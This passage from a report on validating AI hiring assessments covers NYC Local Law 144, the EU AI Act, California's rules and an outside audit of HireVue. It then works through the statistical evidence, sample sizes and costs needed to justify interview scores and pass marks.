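Private plaintiffs and state agencies are now the most likely to demand proof from a US employer that its tools are valid. An employer that stops validating its tools takes the risk that the courts will reject the Justice Department's reading of the law.

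### States, New York City and the European Union

Most of the rules written specifically for hiring software require notice or an audit of group differences. Few of them touch validity.

| Rule | What it requires of employers or vendors | Evidence that scores are valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act (2020) | Tell applicants that AI will analyse the recording, explain how it works and what it evaluates, get consent | No |
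| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from January 2026 | Give notice of AI use, avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | Get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, notify candidates | No |
| California civil rights regulations on automated decisions (October 2025) | Avoid discriminatory systems, keep records for four years | Yes, if the system has an adverse impact and the employer wants to defend it |
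| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Document the system, manage risks and data quality, allow human oversight, state its accuracy | In part |

New York's audit is a weak check. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. If two equal-sized groups differ by 0.20 standard deviations, the ratio of the lower share to the higher is about .85. If an employer invited only the top tenth, the same scores would give a ratio of about .70. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool that does badly in the audit.

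Of these US rules, California's come closest to requiring validity evidence. They cover systems that analyse facial expression, word choice or voice in online interviews, and they make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants and limit it to inference from biometric data, such as the face or voice. The ban therefore does not cover a personality score based only on a transcript. Hu and colleagues built a system that first describes the emotions in a person's face and voice and then scores the answer. The ban would probably apply to a system like this if an employer used it for hiring.

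A model that infers extraversion directly from muscle movements, as those built by Hickman's team do, is harder to classify. A vendor can argue that the ban doesn't apply because a trait isn't an emotion. Leaving out the emotion step may keep a vendor within the law, but it adds no evidence that the score measures the trait.

The Act separately classifies software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. As passed in 2024, it applied the high-risk duties to these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so vendors need to check the date in the current text. The duties include stating how accurate the system is for its intended purpose. A vendor could try to meet this requirement by reporting how closely the system's scores agree with those of human raters, but that would not show whether the raters were right.

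SIOP's five criteria for AI-based assessments are closer to a complete list. Besides consistent scores and full documentation, they include fair scores, content and scoring that clearly relate to the job, and accurate prediction of performance. SIOP lets professionals decide how much evidence is enough for each.

### An audit of HireVue

Vendors can also commission outside audits. HireVue (2020) published a summary of one by Richard Landers, an industrial-organizational psychologist, who compared the company's video interviews and games with the Uniform Guidelines, SIOP's *Principles* and the *Standards*. A different outside audit accompanied HireVue's January 2021 announcement about facial analysis.

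He collected 983 pages of documents and spent 18 hours in meetings and reading before drafting. He also took the assessments himself, as an applicant would. He thought highly of the job analysis, in which HireVue surveys or interviews 10 to 15 high performers and 10 to 15 of their managers, and of the company's refusal, in its standard interview, to score questions that clients write themselves. He concluded overall that HireVue generally meets or exceeds industry standards and that nothing he found critically undermined its approach.

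Landers warned that his conclusions were only as accurate as the information HireVue gave him. He describes meetings, reading and trying out the product, but no re-analysis of applicants' data. HireVue saw a draft and suggested factual corrections before he finished it. An audit like this can establish that a company has sensible procedures and internally consistent reports, but not that the numbers in those reports are right.

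Landers did not get enough explanation of several of the numbers. HireVue reported an average correlation of .47 with outcomes across 20 studies and 83,569 people, about double the .24 that Liff and colleagues later published for five employers. The company gave the outcomes only brief labels such as "job performance" or "turnover", and Landers objected that he couldn't tell what the figure represented. The flight attendant study in HireVue's white paper, where the outcome was who got hired, may explain the higher correlation. If that study was among the 20, it supplied nearly two-thirds of the people.

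HireVue's retest correlations averaged .72 across competencies, but when the company sorted the results by interval, the correlations fell from .89 on the same day to .74 after 90 to 180 days. Even the lowest of these is above the average, so the company must have calculated the two sets differently, probably by pooling all the competencies in one of them.

Landers also found that agreement among HireVue's raters, which ranged from .48 to .72 depending on the competency, was lower than he would have liked, although he acknowledged that published interviews might not be directly comparable. The evidence that a model trained on one set of questions works on another came from one pair of studies, with correlations of .60 in the first and .50 to .60 in the second. HireVue had checked group pass rates at a cut-off that about two-thirds of applicants pass, which is lenient enough to hide gaps that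 would matter to a selective employer. Landers recommended a separate check on each customer's own applicants.

Landers's most useful finding about a construct came from HireVue's personality game, in which people choose between pictures. The game's manual contained a full multitrait-multimethod matrix, which showed that the game's emotional stability score correlated more strongly with a questionnaire's extraversion scale than with the same questionnaire's emotional stability scale. Landers suspected that the score was closer to a measure of extraversion. He had no such matrix for the interview competencies, so he asked for one showing at least how the competency scores correlate with each other.

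### From the recording to the score

The applicant who scored 62 for conscientiousness fell short of the pass mark of 65. To justify rejecting her, the vendor and the employer need evidence for each step between her recording and the decision.

The first claim is that the applicant would have scored about the same with new answers on another day. To test it, the vendor should pay a random sample of applicants to repeat the interview about two weeks later. The sample has to include people the employer rejected, since those it hired will have a narrower range of scores. The vendor should also promise participants that the second recording can't affect any application. Volunteers from an online panel are easier to find, but their scores may be more or less consistent than those of people who want the job.

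The size of the sample matters a good deal. Suppose the correlation between the two sets of scores is .70. A confidence interval for a correlation takes three steps:

1. Transform the correlation: ½ × ln((1 + .70) / (1 − .70)) = 0.867.
2. Add and subtract 1.96 / √(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of people. With 100 people this margin is 0.199, and with 400 it is 0.098.
3. Transform both ends back into correlations.

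| People retested | 95% confidence interval for the reliability | Share of the top half who would place there again |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | .58 to .79 | 70% to 79% |
| 400 | .65 to .75 | 72% to 77% |

Quadrupling the sample makes the confidence interval about half as wide. A vendor that measures a reliability of .70 in 100 people can't quite show that the true value is at least .60, but the same result in about 130 people would be enough.

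Retesting won't reveal errors caused by something present on both occasions, such as a dark room or a regional accent. To detect these errors, the file needs the altered copies and corrected transcripts described in earlier sections, with recordings from second-language speakers and speakers of different dialects. If the scores come from a general-purpose language model, the file also needs the correlation between repeated runs.

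The claim would fail if reliability were too low for the decision, or if a noticeable share of people crossed the pass mark when only the lighting or the transcript changed. Even a reliability of .70 leaves doubt about the result of the applicant who scored 62. If scores in her pool average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, about 31% of people who get 62 would reach 65 on a second attempt. An employer could have a person watch the recordings of everyone within a few points of the pass mark.

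### From the score to the construct

If a report labels a score "conscientiousness", the vendor needs to show that the score tracks conscientiousness more closely than anything else. This takes a multitrait-multimethod study, in which the software scores each person on several traits, the same people fill in a questionnaire, and colleagues who have worked with them for a year or more rate the same traits without seeing the software's scores. Raters who watch the recording are not independent enough, because they judge from the same material as the software.

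Working adults are a better sample here than applicants' referees, who have a reason to flatter. The sample should also vary in education and mental ability, so that the vendor can check whether the score correlates more strongly with them than with the trait.

Suppose the score's true correlation is .40 with colleagues' ratings of conscientiousness and .25 with their ratings of extraversion, and the two ratings correlate .30 with each other. The vendor would then need about 420 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between .40 and .25. No study described so far has compared automated interview scores with colleagues' ratings in a sample that large.

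If the score correlates as strongly with another trait as with the one it is named after, the label is wrong. It would be cheaper for the vendor to remove the trait names from the report and claim only that the score predicts some outcome than to rebuild the model. The vendor would still need evidence for that claim, and it would lose the selling point of telling recruiters what an applicant is like.

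### From the construct to the job

An employer also has to show that the attribute the score reflects, such as conscientiousness, matters in the specific job. The first step is a job analysis, in which supervisors and people who do the work rate how important each attribute is and whether new hires need it on their first day. HireVue's surveys cover both points, which Landers considered a strong basis for selection. Asking about weak performers would also help, because an attribute that everyone in the job already has won't separate good hires from bad ones.

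The file should then report how well the scores correlate with job performance. The cleanest design is to score all applicants, hire for a few months without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with performance a year later. This avoids the range restriction that makes most validity figures hard to interpret. The people rating performance must not know the scores, because a supervisor may be more lenient with someone who scored well.

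About 134 hires are enough to detect a correlation of .24 but far too few to measure it precisely. If a study of that size found a correlation of .24, the confidence interval would run from .07 to .39, or from nearly useless to better than a structured interview. Narrowing the margin to .05 either way would take nearly 1,400 people. Few employers have that many hires in one job, so this part of the file will usually have to combine data from several employers with similar jobs. It should cover every study the vendor has started, including the disappointing ones, because a buyer can learn very little from an average of only the successes.

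The claim fails if job experts say new hires can easily learn the attribute on the job, or if the scores don't predict a reasonably reliable and unbiased measure of performance.

### From the job to the decision

A score can predict job performance without justifying a particular pass mark, so the pass mark needs separate support. Evidence alone can't justify an exact number. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of .24 with performance, a five-point difference in score corresponds to a difference of only 0.12 standard deviations in performance. Showing that people who score 65 to 69 perform better than people who score 60 to 64 would take more than 1,000 hires in each band. In practice, the pass mark mostly reflects how many people the employer has time to interview, and the employer should say so in the file.

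The employer can also check whether performance keeps rising with the score across the whole range. That requires hiring some people who score below the pass mark, perhaps a random tenth of them for a while. If performance levels off above 50, a pass mark of 65 excludes people for no benefit.

This part of the file should also cover what the interview score adds to the tests the employer already uses. If a short questionnaire and an ability test predict performance equally well without the score, the employer has little reason to keep it. The employer may also have a legal problem, since step 3 of a Title VII case depends on whether an equally effective alternative has a smaller disparate impact.

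Testing whether the score predicts equally well for different groups takes the largest samples. If the score correlates .24 with performance for men and .12 for women, detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 1,000 men and 1,000 women with performance data. Detecting a constant error takes fewer people. If women perform 0.20 standard deviations better than men with the same score, about 400 of each would usually be enough to show it. No employer will ever have enough hires from smaller groups, such as people with a particular disability, so for them the file should instead list the accommodations offered and include the results of targeted studies.

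### After a change of model or questions

A vendor that keeps its validation recordings and the matching ratings and performance data can redo much of this work without recruiting new participants.

| What changes | What the vendor can recalculate from stored recordings | What needs new data |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Reliability, agreement with raters, gaps between groups | Nothing, if the recordings include the accents of current applicants |
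| Scoring model or prompt | The same, plus the trait matrix and the correlation with performance | A fresh sample, once the vendor has used the old one to choose between models |
| Questions | Almost nothing, because nobody has answered the new ones | Answers, ratings, a retest, and in time performance data |
| Job or country | Very little | Job analysis, local ratings, performance data |
| Pass mark | Pass rates for each group | Nothing |

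The recalculation is still needed when the old and new models agree closely. If their scores correlate .95, about one in ten people in the old model's top half will fall into the new model's bottom half. The vendor should report how many people pass under one model and fail under the other at each client's pass mark.

New questions take more work by comparison, which is a good argument for HireVue's refusal to score answers to questions that clients write. Moving from fixed questions to an AI interviewer that asks follow-ups is an even bigger change, because no two applicants get the same interview, and the vendor has to redo nearly everything. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that is substantially modified also needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements.

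### The cost of the file

The Office of Legal Counsel complains that the Guidelines force employers into costly validation studies, and into even costlier lawsuits over whether those studies are good enough. This complaint has some merit. A typical employer has no psychologist on staff to work through 34 items of documentation, and it would be wasteful for every customer of the same software to validate it separately.

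The data collection is less expensive than the objection suggests, though. A vendor could pay 400 people €50 each to repeat an interview (€20,000), pay two colleagues of each of 420 people €20 each for ratings (about €17,000), and pay trained raters to score those 420 people's interviews at about €15 per person, as in the GPT-4 study (about €6,000). The total is roughly €43,000, and psychologists' time might double it. By Liff's estimate, scoring by software saves a single employer with 25,000 applicants about 12,500 hours a year, which is worth €375,000 at €30 an hour.

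Performance data take longer to collect, but employers already hold most of them. Vendors can pool results from customers with similar jobs, as the Uniform Guidelines encouraged under the name "cooperative studies." They can also reduce the evidence they need by claiming less. A vendor that stops attaching trait names to its scores doesn't need the matrix, and an employer who uses scores only to decide which recordings a recruiter watches first needs less evidence than one who uses them to reject people automatically.

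A firm that hires six accountants a year cannot afford a study that would show whether the score works there. It can use a vendor's evidence if the vendor has studied accountants in comparable firms. Otherwise it would do better to have two people watch the recordings and rate them against a written scale. For 60 applicants, this takes 60 hours in total if each rater spends half an hour per applicant.
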